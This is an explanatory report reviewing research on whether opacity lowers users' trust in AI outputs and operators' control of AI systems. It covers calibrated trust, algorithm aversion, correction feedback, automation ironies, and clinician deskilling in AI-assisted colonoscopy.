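# User trust in AI outputs and operators' control of AI systems

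## What do trust, control and understanding mean, and whose are they?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems advise doctors, sort applications and carry out long tasks on computers, and the people who depend on them often cannot follow how the systems produce their outputs. A system is *opaque* to a person who cannot follow its workings. People usually make two claims about opacity together: as a system becomes harder to understand, its users trust its outputs less, and the organisation that runs it loses control of it.

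*Human oversight of AI*, a psychology article in the magazine In-Mind, says that people may distrust a hospital chatbot because it might give inaccurate and unexplainable outputs. On control, Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that people can intervene effectively only when they understand how the system makes its decisions.

The claim that opacity reduces users' trust and the claim that it reduces operators' control could each be true without the other. A doctor may completely trust a system she does not understand, even though its opacity has reduced the hospital's control over it. Or she may refuse to use the system even though the hospital knows exactly when to switch it off and can do so. Freiman, McAndrews and colleagues (2025), in *'Opacity' and 'Trust'*, dispute the claim about trust, arguing that less opacity does not always bring more trust and that the relationship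 depends on context.

### The people around one tool

Whether "people" trust or control an AI system depends on which people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a tool that examines computed tomography (CT) scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions of the scan and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist or an emergency doctor looks at the highlighted regions and the images, and decides under time pressure what to do. The doctor may miss a bleed, find it too late, or order treatment the patient does not need.

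This doctor is the *user*, the person who receives the system's outputs and acts on them. The hospital is the *operator*, the organisation that puts the system to use. The term also covers the staff who run the system, and EU law calls the organisation a deployer. An *overseer* is someone the hospital assigns to watch the tool and step in when needed. Gaube and colleagues describe two at the hospital: a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, meaning a change in the tool's performance over time. The *developer* is the company that built and trained the model. Its staff can look at results across many scans and retrain the model if it is getting worse.

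One person can hold two of these roles. A radiologist who corrects the tool's error on a single patient is both using the tool and overseeing it. The patient holds none of these roles but bears most of the harm.

The radiologist can overrule one output but cannot change the model. The developer, who can change the model, never meets the patient. So "the humans have control" may be true of the hospital, its staff and its supplier as a group but not of any one of them.

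### Why a system is opaque, and to whom

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources, each of which needs a different remedy: companies keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the technical skill to read code, and machine learning operates on a scale that human reasoning cannot follow.

If the developer of the head-scan tool will not tell the hospital which scans it used for training, the problem is secrecy, and a contract, a disclosure law or an auditor with access could end it. Even if the developer publishes everything, the radiologist, who does not read code, still needs training or an expert she trusts to read it for her. The developer's own engineers have the access and the skill, but the model's output depends on a vast number of internal values that nobody chose individually, and disclosure and training do not solve that.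 The engineers can study what the model's internal activity represents (the field called *mechanistic interpretability*), build a simpler model, or test the model's behaviour without trying to follow its workings.

Even when a model is simple enough to read, a user may not be able to judge it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) discusses the decision tree, a model that works through a series of simple tests. Anyone can follow a small tree, but a layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning about the task looks like cannot tell whether the tree's reasoning is good.

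They also describe a kind of understanding that consists of knowing when a model is likely to be right, which has little to do with knowing how it works. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip, and an explanation reveals that it does much better on some types of case than on others. The model's accuracy has not changed, but its user can now anticipate when it will be right. Likewise, a radiologist who knew that the scan tool tends to miss very small bleeds (an invented weakness) would know something valuable about it without knowing how it works. "Understanding an AI system" can mean knowing how it works or knowing where it fails, and people who make the claims about trust and control rarely specify which they mean.

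### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The vocabulary of trust comes largely from research on people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote about managers and employees, and defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". On this definition, a person can trust without having any control. They observed that trust has to replace supervision where managers cannot watch their staff directly. They added that strong controls can hinder trust, because people may then attribute good conduct to the controls.

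They also distinguished being willing to take a risk from taking it. An employee who does not trust a colleague may still cooperate in a way that looks like trust from outside, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal.

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, applied this distinction to machines by treating trust as an attitude and *reliance* as a behaviour. (Mayer's "willingness" is closer to what they would call an intention, which is a step nearer to action, but both definitions keep trust separate from the act.) Many things can make reliance differ from trust. A radiologist with a long queue may accept a result she doubts, and another may ignore a tool she trusts because it takes too long to open. An experimenter who counts how often people accept an AI system's advice has measured reliance, and needs a further argument to draw conclusions about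 trust.

Lee and See give a reason to doubt that opacity must destroy trust. People can base trust in a machine on its performance (what it does and has done), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers made it). Opacity hides the process but can leave the performance visible. Jacovi and Miller make a similar distinction with two doctors. Patients believe one because she cites respectable studies and the other because of a long history of correct diagnoses. Opacity rules out only the first kind of trust. Lee and See also argue that trust guides reliance precisely when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely. On that view, opacity creates the need for trust. People might still trust a system less simply because they cannot follow it, but the claim that they do needs evidence.

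*Trustworthiness* is a property of the system. Jacovi and Miller tie it to a "contract", a stated expectation such as "the tool finds nearly all acute bleeds" or "the tool does equally well for men and women". A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can meet it, and it may meet one contract but not another. People can trust an untrustworthy model or distrust a trustworthy one.

Jacovi and Miller call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a radiologist trusts a scan tool because its screen looks polished. A company with money for good designers may also have money for good engineers, so the tool may be excellent. Her trust is still unwarranted, because she would go on trusting the tool if the model got worse and the screen stayed the same. Jacovi and Miller propose an experiment to test for this, in which researchers measure people's trust,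 secretly make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

### Calibrated trust

Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with how well the system performs. Calibrated trust affects what users do with right and wrong outputs.

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance: the doctor treats a bleed that the tool found | *Underreliance*: the doctor dismisses a correct warning |
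| **Output is wrong** | *Overreliance*: the tool reports no bleeding, the doctor agrees, and both miss a bleed | Appropriate rejection: the doctor finds the bleed that the tool missed |

People have long made both errors with older forms of automation. Lee and See recount that the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the ship's navigation system malfunctioned, and it drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake by rejecting automatic controllers, and they lost much of the benefit.

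Trust can be right on average and still lead a user to accept the wrong outputs. Say the scan tool is right on 90 scans out of 100, and a radiologist, knowing this, accepts 90 of its outputs and rejects 10. Her acceptance rate matches the tool's accuracy, but if she picks the 10 at random, she will on average reject nine correct outputs and one wrong one, and let nine wrong ones through. She would make fewer mistakes by accepting everything. Lee and See therefore argue that, besides being calibrated on average, trust should have *resolution*, so that a large difference in what the machine can do produces a large difference in trust. It should also have *specificity*, meaning that it attaches to particular functions and moments rather than to the machine as a whole.

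### Knowing when to act and being able to act

*Control*, likewise, has two parts: telling when a system needs correcting, and being able to correct it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask when a person who supervises a system can actually reduce its risks. That person needs "causal power", an action available to them that would make a difference, and "epistemic access", enough knowledge to tell when to take it and which action to take. (Their full account also requires self-control and fitting intentions.)

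The form of the power depends on the setting. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the supervisor can disregard the recommendation and report problems to the supplier. Someone who can only watch has no control, however well they understand what is going wrong. The same is true of someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that coworkers routinely ignore.

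A working stop button is no use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They will press it too late, or press it at every odd noise until the factory removes it.

Sterz and colleagues allow the supervisor to be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, so long as they know enough to reduce the risk. Liu and Xu set a stronger condition, which is that people understand how the system decides. A radiologist who can see the bleed in the image herself can correct the scan tool without any idea of how it works, because her knowledge is of brains and scans. The stronger condition becomes plausible where the user has no independent view of the right answer, for instance with a forecast that nobody can check for months. The user then has little to go on except the system's workings and its past record. So the claim that opacity deprives operators of control is probably strongest for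 tasks where people cannot check the output directly.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A person who decides whether to overrule an AI system can go wrong in two separate ways, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate them with signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Suppose that each of the scan tool's outputs leaves the radiologist with some degree of suspicion. Her *sensitivity* is how well her suspicions separate wrong outputs from right ones. Her *threshold* is how suspicious she has to be before she steps in. (Langer and colleagues speak of response bias, the tendency to report an error given the evidence that one perceives.)

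If she raises her threshold, she overrules fewer correct outputs but lets more errors through, and lowering it does the reverse. She can make fewer of both mistakes only by becoming more sensitive. The random radiologist in the earlier example had no sensitivity, so no choice of threshold could have helped her.

Understanding a system, especially where it fails, should raise a user's sensitivity, while trust should move the threshold, because a person who trusts the tool wants stronger evidence before overruling it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which designs tests of how well people work with an AI assistant, treats calibrated trust as a threshold in the right place, with overreliance too lenient a setting and reflexive suspicion too strict. If this is right, anything that makes users more trusting but no more discerning will lead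 them to overrule fewer correct outputs but miss more errors. That may be acceptable when errors do little harm, but it seldom is when a patient's brain is bleeding.

An experiment shows that the two quantities can change separately. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some participants had no AI help, some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools that made no recommendation. Participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present than those who worked alone. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this shift. Participants who knew more about the task were more sensitive,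 but their thresholds were no different.

This fits the division of labour between understanding and trust but does not quite establish it. Benk and Miller measured the threshold for accepting a theme, not for overruling the AI system. They also did not measure trust, so something else about a recommendation may have shifted the threshold. Higher sensitivity went with knowledge of word puzzles, not knowledge of how the AI system worked.

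## Do people trust an AI system less when they do not understand it?

Researchers usually test this by showing some people only a system's output and showing others the output with an *explanation*, which is information about why the system gave that output. If people trust a system less when they do not understand it, explanations should raise their trust.

### Ninety studies of explanation and trust

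*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025) is the broadest summary. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for computer-science papers from 2017 to 2024 that mentioned both explainability and trust, and kept the 90 of 1,305 that reported usable statistics. Pooling these gave a correlation of 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. People tended to trust more explainable systems more, but explainability was associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust (the correlation squared).

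The results also vary widely around the average. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the true correlation in another such study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4, so explanations seem to matter a fair amount in some settings and hardly at all in others.

The correlation also does not show what causes what. People who already trust a system may read its explanations more generously and call them clearer. And 60 of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, which can count understanding as part of trust. For example, Madsen and Gregor's trust scale has a component for how understandable a system seems, and researchers have adapted from it the statement "It is easy to follow what the system does." A clear explanation will make people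 agree with that statement, and so raise their trust score, even if they become no more willing to depend on the system. Nobody knows how much of the 0.196 correlation comes from this overlap.

Atf and Lewis also focused on non-generative AI, such as programs that sort cases into categories. A chatbot asked for its reasons gives a fluent paragraph rather than a chart of which variables mattered, and people may respond to the two quite differently.

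### Experiments that change what people understand

An explanation may leave its reader none the wiser, so the better experiments check whether people understood anything. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021) reports one that did. Its participants saw either a model whose workings were visible or a black box, and the models used either few or many pieces of information. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, so they did understand it better. They did not follow its predictions any more closely. (They were also worse at catching its large mistakes, which bears on whether explanations improve decisions.)

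A single experiment can compare understanding with other influences on trust. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants saw each couple's ages, their ratings of each other and a score for shared interests, and gave a probability. They then saw the same couples again, along with predictions from an AI system that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. They earned up to $5 for accuracy.

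Some participants saw only the AI system's prediction. Others also saw a chart of the variables that mattered most, either to the model in general or for that particular couple. Half of the participants in each of these three conditions learned after every prediction what the couple had actually done, which Ahn and colleagues call outcome feedback. This made six groups.

To measure how far people followed the advice, the researchers used a quantity called weight of advice:

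weight of advice = (initial prediction − final prediction) / (initial prediction − AI prediction)

Suppose a participant first gives a couple a 40% chance, the AI system's estimate is 80%, and she revises hers to 60%. She has moved halfway to the system's estimate, so her score is 0.5. She would score 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it. The researchers call this "behavioral trust", but in this report's terms it is reliance.

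They ran the experiment twice, with people recruited from two different websites. Outcome feedback raised the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations both times, while the charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15. Only one of the four estimates for the charts was statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers changed how they treated cases where the person and the AI system already nearly agreed. The charts may still have had a small effect, since all four estimates were positive and the ranges of uncertainty around them were wide. But learning what the model had got right clearly increased people's reliance on its advice more than learning which variables it used.

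Feedback had mixed effects on how participants used the AI system's advice. The share of revisions that went past the system's figure rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. A participant who answers 95% when the system says 80% gets a higher score than one who adopts its advice exactly, though she has not simply deferred to it. Participants who followed the advice and then learned that their first guess was better often went against it on later couples. Accuracy improved only slightly, and the improvement was statistically significant in just one of the two runs.

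People can also trust a system because of who made it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of the calculation, but it did little to change their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company. Lee and See would call this trust in a machine's purpose, which requires no knowledge of its process.

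Understanding a model can also lower trust. A user may discover that it ignores something important, or see how it works and conclude that she could do the job better herself. Lower trust may be justified, at least in the first case.

### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

People were reluctant to use algorithms before opaque AI existed. In the twentieth century, psychologists repeatedly showed that simple statistical formulas, which add up a few weighted facts about a person, predicted outcomes at least as well as experts did. Many practitioners kept using their own judgment, even though anyone could read the formulas.

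In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that seeing an algorithm err puts people off using it. They ran five experiments with more than 2,300 people in total. In three, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. In four of the experiments, participants saw the results of the model, a human forecaster (usually themselves), both, or neither before choosing which of the two to bet on.

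The model was better every time. The human forecasters made 15–29% more error in the student task and 90–97% more in the airline task, so everyone should have bet on the model. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Among participants who saw both forecasters at work, 83% watched the model beat the human, and even they were less likely to choose it than those who had never seen it perform. (In one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference was not statistically significant.)

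In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts. Seeing the human's forecasts did not significantly lower confidence in the human, even though those forecasts had larger errors than the model's. After seeing the model's forecasts, people were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most bet on the human.

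These participants were never told how the model worked, only that it was sophisticated, that "thoughtful analysts" had built it, and what data it used. Most of those who had not seen it perform still chose it. The model was just as opaque before people saw its mistakes as afterwards, so opacity alone cannot explain the change in their trust.

Not understanding the model might still have made people lose more trust in it after it erred. Someone who can't tell why a model got one applicant wrong can't tell whether the mistake was a fluke or will happen every time, and an explanation could settle that. Dietvorst and colleagues did not vary how much people knew about the model. They thought transparency might make people more comfortable with the model, or make it more obvious that the model would err.

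The 2015 findings seem hard to reconcile with the speed-dating experiment, in which feedback on outcomes made people rely on the AI system more. Prior expectations may explain part of the difference. In one of the airline experiments, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only 6. People who expect that much will be disappointed by almost any track record. The form of the decision also differed. The speed-dating participants could move part of the way towards the advice for each couple, whereas the 2015 participants had to commit to the model or the human in advance.

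*Algorithm Aversion* therefore doesn't show that people dislike algorithms in general, although other researchers often cite it as if it did. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point this out in *Algorithm appreciation* and argue that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment.

### Being allowed to adjust the output

If people avoid algorithms partly because the choice is all-or-nothing, they should be more willing to use one they can adjust slightly. The same three researchers tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics test, having learned beforehand that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could use their own forecasts or the model's. The researchers varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose them.

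| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first experiment | Chose the model, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% | not tested |
| Change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Change each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

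People were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment they were allowed hardly mattered. The forecasts were typically wrong by 17.5 percentiles, so being able to move them by 2 gave people almost no control, yet it increased their willingness to use the model almost as much as being able to move them by 10. Those allowed 2 percentiles did not use the full amount, changing the forecasts by 1.33 on average. They were more accurate than people who could change nothing, because more of them used the model.

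In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers had assigned, learned how far off those forecasts were, and chose a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30% chose to use the model without any changes in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to use its exact forecasts in the first. The comparison is slightly unfair because people who had to use the model's exact forecasts had made none of their own, so they had no evidence of how bad theirs would have been.

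This happened without anyone learning more about how the model worked. The effect also seems to occur with human forecasts. Letting people make small adjustments raised the share who accepted another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%.

Mayer and colleagues warned that strong controls over employees can hinder trust. Here, a weak control over a model made people more willing to use it. This helps a company whose model is good, but it is worrying when the model is bad, because a control can reassure people even if it is too weak to correct anything, and so can human oversight.

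### Correcting a system's mistakes

Users who can correct a system also have to look closely at its errors. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) describes an experiment in which 153 people reviewed 90 images with boxes around human faces, supposedly drawn by an AI system. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, and 18 of the images contained errors. Some participants only marked each image as right or wrong. Others also deleted wrong boxes and added missing ones, and believed that the system was learning from their corrections.

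The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, as if it had learned. The researchers suspect that spending time repairing errors makes those errors easier to remember.

The effect on trust has not been reliably reproduced. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) extended the study and was written by the same researchers. Its abstract reports that corrections lowered trust, but trust scores did not differ significantly in any of its three experiments. The first experiment repeated the face-detection task with 107 people and some of the original data. Those who corrected the boxes had a worse impression of how the system had changed over time. Whether people believed it was learning from them made no detectable difference.

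In the other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a program decided whether passages came from history or computer-science textbooks and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's decisions, and some also rewrote its list of words. Those who rewrote the list had to engage with the program's reasons in detail, but they did not trust it more than those who gave no feedback. Everyone came to think that the program was improving, though its accuracy never changed.

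Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the kind of correction matters. Whether a face is inside the box is a matter of fact, so each fix confirms that the system made a mistake. Which words best mark a passage as history is partly a matter of opinion, so changing the list feels more like customizing the system. This could also explain why adjustable forecasts were so popular in the 2016 experiments. But the suggestion remains a guess, because the 2026 experiments differed in other ways, including the explanations that came with the text task.

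### Fluent answers

The wording of a chatbot's answer can affect how much people trust it. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people were more confident in a language model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though answers with longer explanations were no more likely to be correct.

In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the extra confidence is unwarranted, because the length of an answer is unrelated to whether it is right. A length effect would also mislead anyone who used trust scores to judge explanations. A developer could add two paragraphs of padding, see trust scores rise, and conclude that users now understood the system better.

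### Distrusted and widely used

Opinion surveys in 2025 and 2026 found wide distrust of AI, while OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than a billion weekly users. Many people appear to rely regularly on a technology they say they don't trust.

Some of them may be inconsistent, but the two facts are compatible. A survey question about "AI" can bring to mind job losses, faked videos or the companies behind the technology, and a person may be gloomy about all of these and still expect a chatbot to convert a recipe correctly. This person's trust attaches to a particular function, which Lee and See call specificity, and a single question about AI in general cannot measure it.

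Low stakes would produce the same pattern. If a clumsy email draft takes a minute to fix, asking for one requires very little trust. Usage figures also count requests, whether or not people rely on the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose counts as a weekly user whether they take that dose or call a pharmacist first. Others use AI because their employer tells them to, much like the employee in Mayer and colleagues' example who cooperates with a colleague he doesn't trust.

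To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to ask people how much they trust the system on particular tasks and record what the same people do with its answers. If low stakes are the reason, people should check more as mistakes become more serious. If trust varies by task, they should check less on tasks where they think the system is good, even when a mistake would be serious. National polls and user counts, taken separately, can't show either pattern.

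People use AI systems they do not understand. Hardly any of those billion users could explain how a language model produces a sentence. People do tend to trust a system slightly more when it comes with an explanation, at least in questionnaires and with older kinds of AI. In studies of what people do, this effect is smaller or absent, and seeing the system's track record or being able to adjust its output slightly makes more difference.

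Most of this evidence comes from students and paid online volunteers who stood to lose a few dollars. A doctor or a judge may have to justify a decision to the person it affects, and the model's good record may not be enough of a reason. Opacity could therefore matter more to them than it did to these participants.

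## How does poor understanding weaken an operator's control?

People's poor understanding of the systems they use would matter less if someone reliably caught the systems' mistakes. Organisations usually give that job to a person, often the one who did the work before it was automated. According to a 1983 argument about machines far simpler than today's AI systems, this arrangement undermines itself.

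### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the work left to operators of industrial plants after engineers have automated most of a process. Engineers automate whatever they can specify, which leaves the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little support. The operator has to monitor the system and, when it is not working, take over or call someone more experienced.

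Suppose a control system runs a chemical plant during normal operation, and the operator steps in only when something goes wrong. The plant is then in an unusual state, so stabilising it takes more skill than running it normally. But the operator has spent months watching screens and has had little practice. A more advanced control system can therefore make the operator's contribution more important while leaving the operator less able to provide it.

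It is also ironic that a company asks the operator to check the machine's work after installing the machine because it did the job more reliably or cheaply than the operator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which applies Bainbridge's reasoning to her own field, adopts her definition of an irony as a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve.

These problems can arise even when the machine is not opaque. Researchers have since applied the argument to machine learning and identified four difficulties: people cannot process enough information, cannot stay attentive, become complacent, and lose their skills. Making a system fully transparent would ease some of these difficulties but not others.

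### More than a person can check

A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can therefore check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has little basis for judging even that.

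Speed and complexity can both make an AI system hard to control, but only complexity makes it hard to understand. A supervisor may know all ten rules of a trading program by heart, but if it starts making bad trades, it may still make thousands more before she works out which rule is at fault. Complexity adds to the problem if the program is a neural network, because even a skilled engineer with plenty of time may be unable to follow how it reached a decision.

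Transparency would still help people who have time to use it. An engineer who can read the trading rules can find the fault before the program goes live, set a limit on losses, or repair the program after an accident. So opacity probably reduces an operator's control more before and after a fast failure than during it. Opacity can be decisive during a slower failure, as it was for the first Boeing 737 MAX pilots who struggled against software Boeing had not told them about.

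### Boredom and complacency

Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An operator who understands the machine perfectly will get just as bored. In some partly automated cars, the driver can take her hands off the wheel and her feet off the pedals but must keep watching the road. If the car then hands back control, she has to go from doing almost nothing to handling an emergency within seconds.

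If the driver knew that the car drives well on motorways and badly through roadworks, she could rest on the motorway and concentrate at the roadworks. Knowing where the car fails would help her decide when to pay attention more than knowing how the steering software works.

People who have watched a system work well for a long time become complacent. They assume it will keep working and stop checking it. This happens most when they have other tasks to do at the same time. Experts seem about as prone to complacency as novices, and training does little to prevent it. People generally detect more of an automated system's failures when researchers make it less reliable, so a system that is right nearly all the time may be the most dangerous.

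Checking a reliable system less is sometimes sensible. A nurse who spends less time checking a pump that has failed once in ten years has more time for her patients. Checking less becomes a problem when a single failure can kill someone and the hospital relies on her checks as a safeguard.

Complacency comes from a system's good record, so a transparent system with the same record as an opaque one should produce it too. But when a system is opaque, operators can also misjudge what it does. As cars take over more of the driving, for example, drivers find it harder to tell which tasks are theirs, and they tend to overestimate what the car can do.

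### Skills that people stop using

Physical skills fade without practice. Bainbridge thought mental skills do too, because people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they forget classroom lessons without practical exercises. She warned that experienced operators may lose their skill if they only monitor the system.

Operators who rely on automation lose skills through disuse, and this would happen even with a fully transparent machine. The loss can make a system harder to oversee. A radiologist who can no longer spot a bleed herself cannot check a scan tool's outputs, even though the tool has not changed. In such cases, automation causes the poor understanding that weakens the operator's control.

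*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of this kind. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancerous if left in place. A standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

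In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues used past records to compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

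Without AI assistance, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI system arrived and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms barely changed the estimate. On days when the system was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, more than their unassisted rate in the same months but less than their rate before the system arrived.

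The centres were also much busier in the later period, when examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. Such changes could also explain why detection was lower than before even with the AI system on.

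Other details make the result less alarming. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, and an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

Even if the AI system caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had been practising for 28 years on average and seem unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may instead have changed how they searched for growths. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when an AI system was marking growths. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's main title, propose that doctors who can count on the markings turn their attention to other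 parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI system is absent or wrong. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

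| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases. They suggest the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

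*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) makes that explanation less convincing. At a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms, detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. However, neither this study nor the Norwegian one can rule out a modest loss. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

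The evidence that doctors detect less without AI after getting used to it comes from one study with serious confounders. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost clinical skill. Bainbridge's prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet confirmed it for medical AI.

### Noticing an error and correcting it

An operator with enough time, attention and skill still has to notice errors and act on them. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied both steps in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from one to five on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had secretly replaced some of the AI system's scores with scores at least two points higher or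 lower, and judged 26 of these errors clear enough to analyse.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI system's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors off by two points and 55% of those off by four. The conditions favoured the experts, because the researchers had warned them that the system could be wrong, had tampered with more than a quarter of the scores, and analysed only errors that a viewer could verify from the video.

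These figures show how much sensitivity limits an overseer. In the standard signal-detection model, people with this sensitivity could catch 80% of the errors only by lowering their threshold so far that they also rejected nearly 40% of the correct scores. The problem is worse when errors are rare. If the experts kept their own two rates while checking a system that was wrong once in 100 outputs, they would reject about 22 correct outputs for every error they caught, and most overseers would soon stop objecting.

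The experts rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI system's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their scores.

This is weak evidence that the experts lacked control, because they had scored every video before they saw the AI system's scores. An expert who spotted a planted error usually had good reason to leave her own score unchanged. The experts could not change the AI system's score. If a school published those scores directly, any errors would remain unless someone collected the experts' disagreements and had the authority to act on them. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the experts would have some epistemic access but no causal power.

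### Agents that outpace their supervisors

Checking a score means looking at one output, whereas an AI *agent* takes many actions in sequence, such as running commands or editing files, to finish a task. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current ways of building and using agents make human oversight worse. The paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

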